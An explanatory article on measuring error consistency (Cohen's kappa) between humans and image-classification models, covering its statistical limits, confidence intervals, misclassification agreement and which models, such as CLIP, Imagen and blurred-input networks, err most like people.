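Whether people and models fail on the same images matters to anyone who relies on a person to check a model's answers, because the person will tend to miss mistakes on images that they would also get wrong. It also provides evidence about how the model works. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argued in *Beyond accuracy* that two observers can be using the same strategy only if they find the same images hard. They introduced error consistency to measure this.

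Shared errors don't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that follow different steps but always produce the same list. They argue that observers who share a strategy will have high error consistency, but that high error consistency can also have other causes.

### From agreement to kappa

Suppose a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a model gets 90 right.

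| Invented example | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong:

observed = (74 + 4) / 100 = 0.78

That sounds high, but two accurate observers agree on most images even when their errors are unrelated. As Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2021, two observers with 95% accuracy agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never miss the same one. The next step is therefore to calculate how often two independent observers with these accuracies would agree by chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, then

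expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that agreement could exceed chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.78 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.15

A kappa of 1 means the observers agree on every image, and 0 means they agree only as often as independent observers would. A negative value means each tends to get right what the other gets wrong. Researchers in psychology and medicine have long used this statistic, Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement between human raters. The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading because the calculation also includes correct answers. Geirhos and colleagues chose the name because accurate observers make few errors, and those errors are the most informative about how the observers differ.

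A kappa of 0.15 on 100 images is weak evidence that the person and the model tend to fail on the same images. They share four errors, whereas independent observers with the same totals would share two on average, and four or more about 11% of the time.

Image order can also create false agreement. People may make more mistakes late in a session because they are tired, and if everyone saw the images in the same order, these extra mistakes would tend to fall on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend a different random order for each person.

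### The limit set by unequal accuracies

The model in the example gets ten more images right than the person does, so the two must disagree on at least ten images. The highest possible agreement is therefore 0.90:

highest observed = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| = 1 − 0.10 = 0.90

highest kappa = (0.90 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.62

The pair would reach this limit if the person also missed all ten images that the model missed. Kappa would still be 0.62 instead of 1, because the person would also miss images that the model got right.

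A model with no errors gets a kappa of zero whenever the person makes at least one error. For example, if the model gets all 100 images right and the person gets 80, observed and expected agreement are both 0.80. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove the general result and warn that it can be counterintuitive. A zero normally suggests that two observers' errors are unrelated, but here the model has no errors to compare. If both observers are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

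### Kappa as a share of copied responses

Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive way to read kappa. Imagine that one classifier copies another's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the images. On the rest, it is right or wrong at random. If both have the same accuracy, they agree on all the copied images and agree at the chance rate e on the others:

observed = c + (1 − c) · e

kappa = [c + (1 − c) · e − e] / (1 − e) = c

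When two observers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.3 is the value that would result if one copied 30% of the other's responses, though no actual copying has to occur.

When accuracies differ, kappa also depends on a mismatch factor f:

kappa = c · f, where f = [1 − Σ P₁(y)²] / [1 − Σ P₁(y) · P₂(y)]

Here y is either "right" or "wrong", P₁ is the source classifier's shares of right and wrong responses, and P₂ is the copying classifier's. In the example, if the model copies from the person, f = 0.32 / 0.26 ≈ 1.23, and a kappa of 0.15 corresponds to copying 12.5% of the responses. If the person copies from the model, f = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69, and the same kappa corresponds to about 22%.

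The factor is 1 whenever the source gets exactly half of the images right. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models with a set of human responses of which half are right. Kappa then equals the share of copied responses, whatever the model's accuracy.

This makes kappa easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the limit. A model with 90% accuracy can copy at most 20% of the responses of a person who is right half the time, because copying more would push its error rate above 10%. Its kappa therefore can't exceed 0.2, even if the person also gets wrong every image the model gets wrong.

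### Why two people start with an advantage

Researchers usually compare the kappa between a model and people with the kappa between two people. Klein and colleagues point out that two people usually have closer accuracies than a person and a model do, which by itself raises the kappa between people. The next table shows the effect for a person who gets 80% of the images right.

| Invented example | Accuracy | Highest possible kappa with the person |
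|---|---|---|
| Second person | 82% | 0.94 |
| More accurate model | 95% | 0.35 |
| Less accurate model | 40% | 0.29 |

The effect was large in one of the first experiments with the measure. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues reported an average kappa of 0.331 between people on cue-conflict images, but only 0.068 between people and a ResNet-50. With shape counted as the correct answer, the ten people scored between 62% and 86%, and the ResNet-50 scored 18%. At these accuracies, the highest kappa the network could have reached with each person averages about 0.12, far below 0.331, whichever images it got right. Even the two people whose accuracies differed most could have reached 0.42 with each other.

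The network still behaves differently from people, and its accuracy is low mainly because it follows texture where they follow shape. But the accuracies already show this difference. Comparing the low kappa with 0.331 overstates the added evidence that the network and people also differ in which images they find hard.

Klein and colleagues found similarly large mismatches in many of the conditions in *modelvshuman*, the software package with the 17 image sets. Leaving out those conditions wouldn't solve the problem, because which ones were left out would depend on each model's accuracy. Different models would then be scored on different images, making the comparison unfair.

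### How precise a kappa value is

Earlier studies often reported error consistency as a single number with no margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate the margin by bootstrapping. A program draws N images at random, with replacement, from the N images in an experiment, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn image keeps both observers' results. The program recalculates kappa, repeats the process many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

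For the example with 100 images, a standard approximation gives an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers with equal accuracies and a true kappa of 0.5, and even with 400 trials the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between human-human and human-model consistency in the 2021 study. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, halving it would take about 1,600 trials.

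Intervals are widest when the true kappa is 0.5 and narrower for pairs that agree much less or much more. They are also wider when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, where small samples make kappa too low on average. For example, an observer with a true accuracy of 99% has about a 20% chance of making no errors on 160 images, and kappa is then zero however similar the two observers are.

Bootstrapping needs existing data, but researchers can use the copying model even before an experiment. They can choose two accuracies, a kappa and a number of trials, simulate the responses, and see how wide the interval would be.

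Klein and colleagues also provide a significance test. It simulates many pairs of independent observers with accuracies close to the measured ones and counts how often their kappa is at least as far from zero as the observed kappa. They used it to compare CLIP with a human observer and found a significant relationship in most *modelvshuman* conditions, but not in some where kappa was near zero.

### Which published differences survive

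The *modelvshuman* software scores a model by calculating its kappa with each observer at each distortion level, then averaging over observers, levels and image sets. Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation on 10,000 bootstrap samples. Their results still supported the 2021 study's main finding that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. The exact ranking of the 52 models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours.

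The broad order was still fairly stable. Kendall's tau between the original ranking and the bootstrap rankings averaged 0.88. Tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in reversed order, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. (Klein and colleagues give this share as 88%, which doesn't match their definition of tau.) Models far apart in the ranking therefore probably differ, but a difference of one or two places means little.

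Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to compare them. All 52 models classified the same images, so an unusual sample of images may raise or lower several scores together. Bootstrapping the difference between two models would account for this and might separate some pairs whose intervals overlap. However, the intervals leave out uncertainty about how other people would have responded, because the bootstrap resamples images and not people, and most image sets had only four observers.

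Results for single image sets are less certain than the overall average. The intervals for phase noise, for example, were quite wide. The ranking of the models also depends on the image set. Rankings were positively correlated between every pair of sets, but some correlations were much weaker than others.

In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), Klein and colleagues examined Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain. They divided its vision tests into neural, behavioural and engineering groups. The neural tests compare a model with activity in several visual areas of the brain. The behavioural tests include error consistency, which Brain-Score calculates with the human data from the 2021 study.

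For each condition, Brain-Score divides a model's kappa with people by the kappa between people. If these are 0.15 and 0.40, the model's score is about 0.38. The division accounts for people not fully agreeing with each other, but it doesn't correct for two people being closer in accuracy than a model and a person.

The models' responses to individual images weren't available, so Klein and colleagues couldn't bootstrap the Brain-Score results directly. Instead, they undid the division to recover the original kappa values and simulated responses with the copying model. They also had to guess each model's accuracy, so they used the middle of the range consistent with its kappa. Among the 30 models with the highest error consistency, a vision transformer trained by CLIP's method came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals from these simulations are less reliable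 than those for *modelvshuman* because they depend on the guessed accuracies.

A high overall Brain-Score also doesn't guarantee human-like errors. CORnet-S, a network with brain-inspired recurrent connections, had an exceptionally high Brain-Score when it came out. But Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that its kappa with people on cue-conflict images was 0.066, almost the same as ResNet-50's. Both networks had 18% accuracy, which put the same low limit on their kappa with people. Their kappa with each other, 0.711, is stronger evidence that CORnet-S behaved much like an ordinary network on these images.

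### Designing an experiment

Klein and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- collect at least 1,000 trials from each person or model
- aim for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%
- report confidence intervals and test whether the results are significant
- show how stable a ranking is if they publish one

The 75% target is a compromise. Kappa is easiest to interpret at 50% accuracy, but people may lose motivation when they fail on half of the images. At 75%, the mismatch factor no longer equals 1 for every model, so the accuracies still need to appear next to kappa.

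A typical Tübingen experiment had 1,280 trials per observer, but only 160 at each of eight distortion levels. Researchers can't simply combine the levels to reach 1,000 trials, because differences in difficulty between the levels would raise kappa. Suppose two observers each get 95% right on mild noise and 15% right on strong noise, and that their errors within each level are independent. Kappa is zero at both levels. If each level has the same number of images, both observers have an overall accuracy of 55%, and the combined data give

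expected = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505

observed = (0.905 + 0.745) / 2 = 0.825

kappa = (0.825 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.65

The apparent agreement arises entirely because both observers find strong noise harder. To avoid this, the 2021 study calculated kappa separately at each level and averaged the values. That makes each value imprecise, but averaging many of them reduces the uncertainty of the final score. An experimenter who wants a precise value for one distortion could instead show many more images at a single level.

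### Whether the wrong answers are the same

Suppose one observer mistakes a bear for a cat and another mistakes it for a book. Both are wrong, so error consistency counts this as agreement. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed misclassification agreement to detect such differences. They compared it to a multiple-choice exam, where two students may choose the same wrong option because they share a misunderstanding or because the question is ambiguous.

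The calculation uses only the images that both observers get wrong. Let o be the share of these on which they give the same wrong answer. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the shares that each observer assigns to category i. Then

misclassification agreement = (o − e) / (1 − e), where e = Σ aᵢ · bᵢ

This measure is also Cohen's kappa, but it is calculated from the categories the observers chose rather than from whether they were right. The correction for chance matters because networks sometimes give the same answer to most distorted images. In the next example, there are 40 images that both observers get wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on 16 of them.

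| How each observer's 40 wrong answers are distributed | Same answer | Expected by chance | Misclassification agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten categories | 40% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Half dog, a quarter cat, a quarter bear | 40% | 37.5% | 0.04 |

Agreement of 40% is far above chance if both observers spread their answers evenly across the categories, but nearly all of it could be coincidence if both often answer "dog" regardless of the image.

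A useful estimate of this measure requires many shared errors. The person and model in the 100-image example share only four, which is far too few, and even 1,000 images would yield only 40 at the same rate.

The two measures often give conflicting results on real data. On 14 of the 17 image sets, Xu and colleagues found pairs of observers with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted images where both observers had low accuracy. Other pairs showed the reverse, mostly where accuracy was high. The researchers recommend caution in interpreting either measure alone.

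Their 2024 paper also introduced class-level error similarity, which compares how each observer's wrong answers are distributed for each true category, such as how often each mistakes bears for cats or dogs. The observers don't need to see the same images, so researchers could use the measure on older experiments, such as those from 2018, in which each person saw a different selection. However, it can't show whether two observers fail on the same image.

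All three measures tended to be higher for pairs of models with more similar internal features. This supports using shared errors as a clue to shared processing, but the researchers had no comparable internal measurements for people.

### Comparing errors at similar levels of difficulty

Averaging over distortion levels can also hide changes in how people fail. In their 2026 analysis, Xu and colleagues therefore grouped conditions by how difficult they were for people. Accuracy p has log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), and the difficulty score is

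score = (mean log-odds in the condition − mean log-odds without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion

On undistorted images, the log-odds of human accuracy had a mean of 2.14 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Human accuracy of about 50% has log-odds near zero, so its score is about −7.6, meaning 7.6 standard deviations below that mean. A statistical model then sorted the scores into four groups, from nearly undistorted to extreme. The second most extreme group was the least clearly defined, probably because few conditions fell in that range.

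Under mild distortion, people often failed on the same images and gave the same wrong answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that these images contain "false leads" that lead different people to the same wrong category. As difficulty increased, misclassification agreement between people fell faster than error consistency. At 5% contrast, for example, people agreed strongly on which images they could recognise but much less on what they thought the others showed. Under a mild version of eidolon warping, however, error consistency was fairly low but misclassification agreement was very high.

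The pattern of people's wrong answers was also more strongly related to difficulty than to the type of distortion. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be chance, because people make few errors in the easier conditions.

In the extreme group, people did no better than guessing, and both measures fell close to zero even between two people. This is an exception to the 2020 claim by Geirhos and colleagues that zero error consistency means two observers aren't using the same strategy. Two people looking at an unrecognisable image presumably process it similarly, but they guess correctly on different images. A low kappa between a person and a model is therefore informative only on images where people agree with one another.

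## Which models make errors like people's

In their 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues calculated both accuracy and error consistency for all 52 models. The best models had higher average accuracy than people, but no model's errors matched people's, image by image, nearly as closely as people's errors matched each other's. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, ranked only 45th for error consistency.

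### Models mostly agree with each other

Geirhos and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On the sketches, most of them failed on much the same images. This group included supervised and self-supervised CNNs, adversarially trained CNNs and vision transformers. People also tended to fail on the same images as one another, but these were different from the images the models failed on.

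A few models trained on very large datasets, especially CLIP and SWSL, fell between people and standard models. They were the first models Geirhos and colleagues had found whose errors resembled people's more than standard models' errors did.

On images like these, most networks would miss the same ones even if their designs differ, so using several to check each other's answers would catch fewer mistakes than someone might expect.

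The next table gives each group's error consistency with people, averaged over the 17 image sets.

| Group | Models | Training images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised CNNs | 24 | 1.3 million | 0.153–0.212 |
| Self-supervised CNNs | 8 | 1.3 million | 0.138–0.180 |
| Adversarially trained CNNs | 5 | 1.3 million | 0.178–0.240 |
| Vision transformers | 3 | 1.3 million | 0.216–0.223 |
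| Vision transformers | 2 | 14 million | 0.206 and 0.209 |
| BiT-M | 6 | 14 million | 0.204–0.252 |
| Noisy Student | 1 | 300 million | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 1 | 400 million | 0.281 |
| SWSL | 2 | 940 million | 0.211 and 0.237 |

Two people compared with each other score about 0.4 on the same scale. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) put the human average at 0.43 in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, while Chang Ortega and colleagues use 0.39.

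A regression by Geirhos and colleagues linked larger datasets and transformer architectures to higher error consistency, but the effect of data varied between models. The smallest BiT-M model scored 0.240, compared with 0.208 for an ordinary ResNet-50, but the SWSL version of ResNet-50 scored only 0.211 after training on 940 million images. The two transformers trained on extra data scored slightly lower than the same designs without it. Differences this small are within the uncertainty that Klein and colleagues later calculated for these scores.

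In the regression, the effect of data also depended on whether training was supervised. That result probably comes from CLIP alone, because all eight self-supervised models were trained on ImageNet.

Noisy Student shows why the correction for chance matters. It had the highest raw agreement with people of any model, 76.4%, mostly because both it and the observers were right so often. After the correction, it ranked below many far less accurate models.

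Adversarial training had the opposite effect. Between the weakest and strongest settings, error consistency (kappa) rose from 0.178 to 0.240, although average accuracy fell. Shape bias also rose, which brings a network's accuracy on cue-conflict images closer to people's and so allows a higher kappa on those images. But cue conflict is only one of 17 equally weighted image sets, so its kappa would have to rise by more than 1 to raise the average by 0.062 on its own. The networks' errors must therefore have become more like people's on other sets too.

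### Five image sets and the other twelve

The average combines two patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, edge images, cue-conflict images and blurred images, a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency almost perfectly. On the other twelve sets, the errors of more accurate models were no more like people's than those of less accurate models. CLIP and SWSL came close to human-level consistency on the sketches, but a large gap remained on the other twelve sets.

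The best models were still less accurate than people on these five sets, but more accurate on the other twelve. This suggests a partly mathematical explanation, because kappa can be high only when two observers have similar accuracies. The upper limit on kappa therefore rises as a model approaches human accuracy and falls once the model moves ahead.

The limit can't explain the rise on the five sets. If a model's errors were unrelated to people's, its kappa would stay at zero however accurate it became, so the rise shows that the better models shared more of people's successes and failures. The flat result on the twelve is harder to interpret, because a falling limit could have cancelled out some real improvement.

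### Do the models share shortcuts?

Geirhos and colleagues suggested that models agree because they learn the same shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that happens to predict the category in the training images, such as a typical texture or background. Two networks trained on the same photographs can learn the same shortcut, even if one is a CNN and the other a transformer.

From this idea, they predicted that changing a network's training images would alter its errors more than changing its architecture would. They also predicted that a standard ResNet-50 would agree more with a flexible network than with one too restricted to learn the same features.

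They tested the first with a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, and the second with a vision transformer and BagNet-9, a network that can use only very small patches of the image.

| Error consistency with a standard ResNet-50 | Sketches | Stylized | Edges | Silhouettes | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training images | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50, stylized training images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
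| Vision transformer (ViT-S) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five sets, although the difference was small for silhouettes in the first test and for cue-conflict images in the second. The idea doesn't explain why silhouettes and edge images gave such different results in the first test, since neither contains surface texture. Each of those sets has only 160 images, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

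Differences in accuracy again complicate the comparison. The ResNet-50 trained on stylized images had seen pictures like those in the stylized test set, so it probably recognised many more of them than the standard network did. That alone would push kappa down towards 0.09. BagNet-9's accuracy was probably too low for a high kappa. The results support the shortcut explanation, but the size of the differences in kappa doesn't directly measure how much the networks' features differ.

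### Models that are far more accurate than people

Li and colleagues used the LAION-C images to test whether models that clearly beat people fail on the same images as people do. Error consistency between the models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Superhuman accuracy therefore doesn't imply human-like errors, and when people fail on images that some of these models get right, the cause must be more than chance lapses.

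A low kappa is stronger evidence of different errors on some distortions than on others. On Luminance Checkerboard, the best vision model scored more than 45 points higher than the average observer. Going by their overall accuracies, its kappa with that observer couldn't exceed about 0.03, so a value near zero would add almost no information beyond the accuracies themselves. On Glitched, the lead was only about 7 points, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.81, so a value near zero would be strong evidence that the two make different errors.

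### Image generators as classifiers

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn the probability of each category given an image, p(y | x). A generative model learns what images look like, and one that generates images from text descriptions can also be used to classify images. The user adds noise to a test image, has the model remove the noise once for each category's description, and chooses the category whose description gives the best reconstruction.

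Jaini and colleagues tested this method in 2023 and concluded that generative classifiers were the most human-like models so far. Their best example was Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google. Wolff and colleagues give its error consistency as 0.31 and its shape bias as 99%, compared with 0.26 and 87% for a version of ViT-22B.

Jaini and colleagues suggested that generative models' human-like errors might come from the generative objective, or from the noise the models learn to remove during training. The first possibility matters for theories of human vision, because some researchers think the brain recognises objects by comparing input from the eyes with an internal model of the world. If training a program to generate images made its errors more human-like, that would be weak evidence for their view.

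### Blurring the input

Wolff and colleagues also noticed that Imagen shrinks each picture from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 before classifying it, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. They tested whether this step alone could make an ordinary discriminative model more human-like.

One experiment used a large CLIP model trained on 2 billion images and changed only the test images, without retraining the model. One version shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. Another applied a Gaussian blur with a width (σ) of 2.5 pixels, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours.

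| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

Blurring halved the remaining gap between Imagen and people, from 0.12 to 0.06. The improvement appeared on all types of distortion, and almost every other model Wolff and colleagues tried also improved, including ordinary CNNs. As the blur got stronger, shape bias kept increasing, but error consistency peaked and then fell.

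The figure for shrunken images is the most convincing, because Imagen's design fixed the resolution in advance, whereas Wolff and colleagues picked the blur width that scored best on the benchmark itself. The learned filter had even more opportunity to fit these particular observers, because it had 12,544 adjustable values and they trained and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They limited overfitting by forcing the filter to be smooth and sparse, but 0.38 is still not a fair estimate of how it would do on new images. The filter is mainly useful because it could have kept any mix of coarse and fine detail but kept mostly coarse detail.

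Blurring also lowered CLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average, which makes a higher kappa mathematically possible. But matching people's accuracy isn't enough to produce a high kappa. Imagen was about equally accurate and had a kappa of only 0.31, and the CLIP model in the 2021 study had an average accuracy of 70.8% and a kappa of 0.281. When Wolff and colleagues removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, accuracy dropped sharply and error consistency was low.

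These results weaken the argument that human-like errors require a generative model. They don't prove that shrinking the image made Imagen human-like, because the same effect could have different causes in CLIP and Imagen. At the same resolution, CLIP's shape bias was 91% and Imagen's was 99%, so the generative objective might still contribute to shape bias. Running a generative classifier at full resolution would be a more direct test.

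### Why blur might help

Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because human vision also loses fine detail, especially at a glance. Vision scientists measure this loss with striped patterns called gratings. Contrast sensitivity, the inverse of the lowest contrast at which a person can detect the stripes, depends on the width of the stripes and how quickly the pattern changes. People are most sensitive to stripes of medium width when they view the pattern for a long time, but their sensitivity shifts towards wide stripes when they see it only briefly.

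The researchers used measurements from 1979 to calculate a sensitivity curve for an image shown for 200 milliseconds, the viewing time in the 2021 study. They then fitted a Gaussian blur to this curve, giving more weight to the coarse detail that dominates natural images. The best fit had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that maximised error consistency. Filtering the images with the sensitivity curve gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur.

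This is good evidence because the curve came from separate experiments on people, not from the object-recognition data. The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because Wolff and colleagues assumed that observers saw images 256 pixels wide, but the 2021 images were 224 pixels wide and covered the same visual angle. Correcting for this would make the matching blur about 2.2 pixels wide, which is still close.

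The explanation also predicts that the best filter will change when people look at an image for longer. This is hard to check with error consistency because people given more time make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors comes from lapses of attention or slips of the hand.

Training on blurred images has worked less well than blurring the test images. Wolff and colleagues report that an earlier attempt by Jang and Tong produced only a small gain and stayed well below 0.2. They suggest that a network trained on blur learns to cope with it, which changes its errors again.

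### How high a model could score

A model that makes no errors has an error consistency of zero, so no model can have both perfect accuracy and human-like errors. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency.

For one condition, let p be the model's accuracy, qⱼ the accuracy of observer j, and rⱼ the share of images that both get right. The formula for kappa can then take the form

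kappaⱼ = 2(rⱼ − p·qⱼ) / (p + qⱼ − 2p·qⱼ)

If the model's accuracy is fixed, only rⱼ can change. Each image that the model gets right then adds a fixed amount to its average kappa, depending on which observers also got it right:

wᵢ = Σⱼ (Tᵢⱼ − qⱼ) / (p + qⱼ − 2p·qⱼ)

Here Tᵢⱼ is 1 if observer j recognised image i and 0 otherwise. A model that gets k images right has the highest kappa when those are the k images with the highest weights. Trying every value of k gives the highest possible kappa for the condition, and combining the conditions gives the limit for the whole benchmark.

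The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, well above the 0.43 between two people. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes the errors they share without adding its own. Suppose, for example, that everyone misses the same 20 of 100 images, and each person also misses 10 others that nobody else misses. Two people then have a kappa of about 0.52, while a model that misses only the 20 shared images has a kappa of about 0.74 with each person.

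The calculation uses the observers' actual answers, including their lucky guesses and careless mistakes. No real model could predict all of these, so the practical limit is probably well below 0.674.

Wolff and colleagues also think there is a deeper trade-off, because a machine that is more accurate than people must use features that people don't. That is plausible when the difference in accuracy is very large, but it isn't always true. In the invented example, the model is right on 80% of the images and each person on 70%, but the model could be using exactly the same features as people, without their lapses.

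### Changing only the training objective

Imagen and CLIP differ in much more than their training objective, whereas the 11 networks that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained differ only in how they mix the two objectives. The researchers used the fact that the probability of an image x together with its label y splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part rewards correct classification and the second rewards modelling what images look like. A setting called α controls the balance, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure image modelling.

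Error consistency was highest at an α of about 0.5 to 0.6, near the middle of the range. Even the best mixture scored lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, two image generators trained on much more data and on text. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human-like vision needs a balance of both objectives.

The comparison between the mixtures and pure classification supports part of this conclusion, since only the objective changed. The other end of the range, an α of 1, is a weaker test because the network never learns which images belong to which category, so it could hardly make human-like classifications. Chang Ortega and colleagues leave this version out of one shape-bias analysis for that reason. Imagen also models images, but it was trained with captions describing them. The result at an α of 1 therefore doesn't show that a generative model with knowledge of categories would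 be less human-like than a mixture.

It may also be compatible with the blur explanation. In a further test, the researchers repeatedly adjusted cue-conflict images to make them more probable according to each network. This weakened fine texture and increased the share of shape answers for networks with an α of at least 0.3, but had almost no effect for the pure classifier. Learning to model images may make a network rely less on fine detail, as blurring does. Testing the pure classifier on blurred images would show how much of the mixtures' advantage remains.

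### Comparing models at the same difficulty

All the scores so far average over mild and severe distortions. Xu and colleagues instead compared models at similar levels of difficulty, using their score based on the log-odds of human accuracy. The score, known in statistics as Glass's Δ, divides by the spread on undistorted images alone, so its unit is the same for every condition. By this score, a blur of 5 pixels, a high-pass filter of 1 pixel and level 8 of one eidolon distortion are about equally hard for people, although they look very different.

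Xu and colleagues call their four difficulty groups, or regimes, reference, near-OOD (a moderate loss of human accuracy), far-OOD (a severe loss) and extreme-OOD. They left the extreme regime out of the model comparison, because people's errors there have no pattern for a model to match. They also left out the reference regime. For the other two, they chose one representative condition per distortion and calculated

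alignment ratio = model–human agreement / human–human agreement

Agreement here is the mean of error consistency and misclassification agreement, so a model scores well if it misclassifies the same images as people and gives the same wrong answers. A ratio of 1 would mean the model agrees with people as much as people agree with each other.

| Regime | Ranking of the 31 models by type |
|---|---|
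| Near-OOD | Image-text models and CNNs ahead of transformers |
| Far-OOD | Image-text models and transformers ahead of CNNs |

The paper's introduction puts CNNs and transformers in the opposite order from this table, but its results, statistical tests and abstract all support the table's order. Under moderate distortion, transformers had higher error consistency than CNNs only on blurred images. Under severe distortion, the error consistency of CNNs fell almost to zero for blur and uniform noise, while transformers did particularly well on the three eidolon distortions.

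Xu and colleagues suggest that CNNs can resemble people under moderate distortion because texture and shape usually still point to the same category. Once fine detail disappears, a network that depends on texture no longer behaves like a person, while transformers can make better use of the remaining coarse detail.

Accuracy might also explain some of the change in ranking. Transformers were often more accurate than the other models on easy images, where models already tend to beat people, and this lowers the transformers' maximum possible kappa. CNNs' accuracy can collapse under severe distortion, which lowers their maximum possible kappa too. Dividing by human–human agreement doesn't correct for either effect.

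The transformer ranking under moderate distortion seems to conflict with the 2021 results, in which all three ImageNet-trained transformers had higher error consistency than all 24 supervised CNNs. But the two analyses measured different things. The 2021 average combined different levels of difficulty and didn't consider which wrong answers the models gave. It also included silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images, which Xu and colleagues don't list among their conditions. Their transformer group was also different and included EfficientNet, which is a CNN.

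Image-text models ranked well in both regimes, and Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from language might make their confusions more like people's. Those models also trained on far more images than most of the others, so the ranking doesn't show whether language or the extra data was responsible. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to human-level agreement on which wrong answer to give, but their agreement with people on which images to get wrong was clearly lower.
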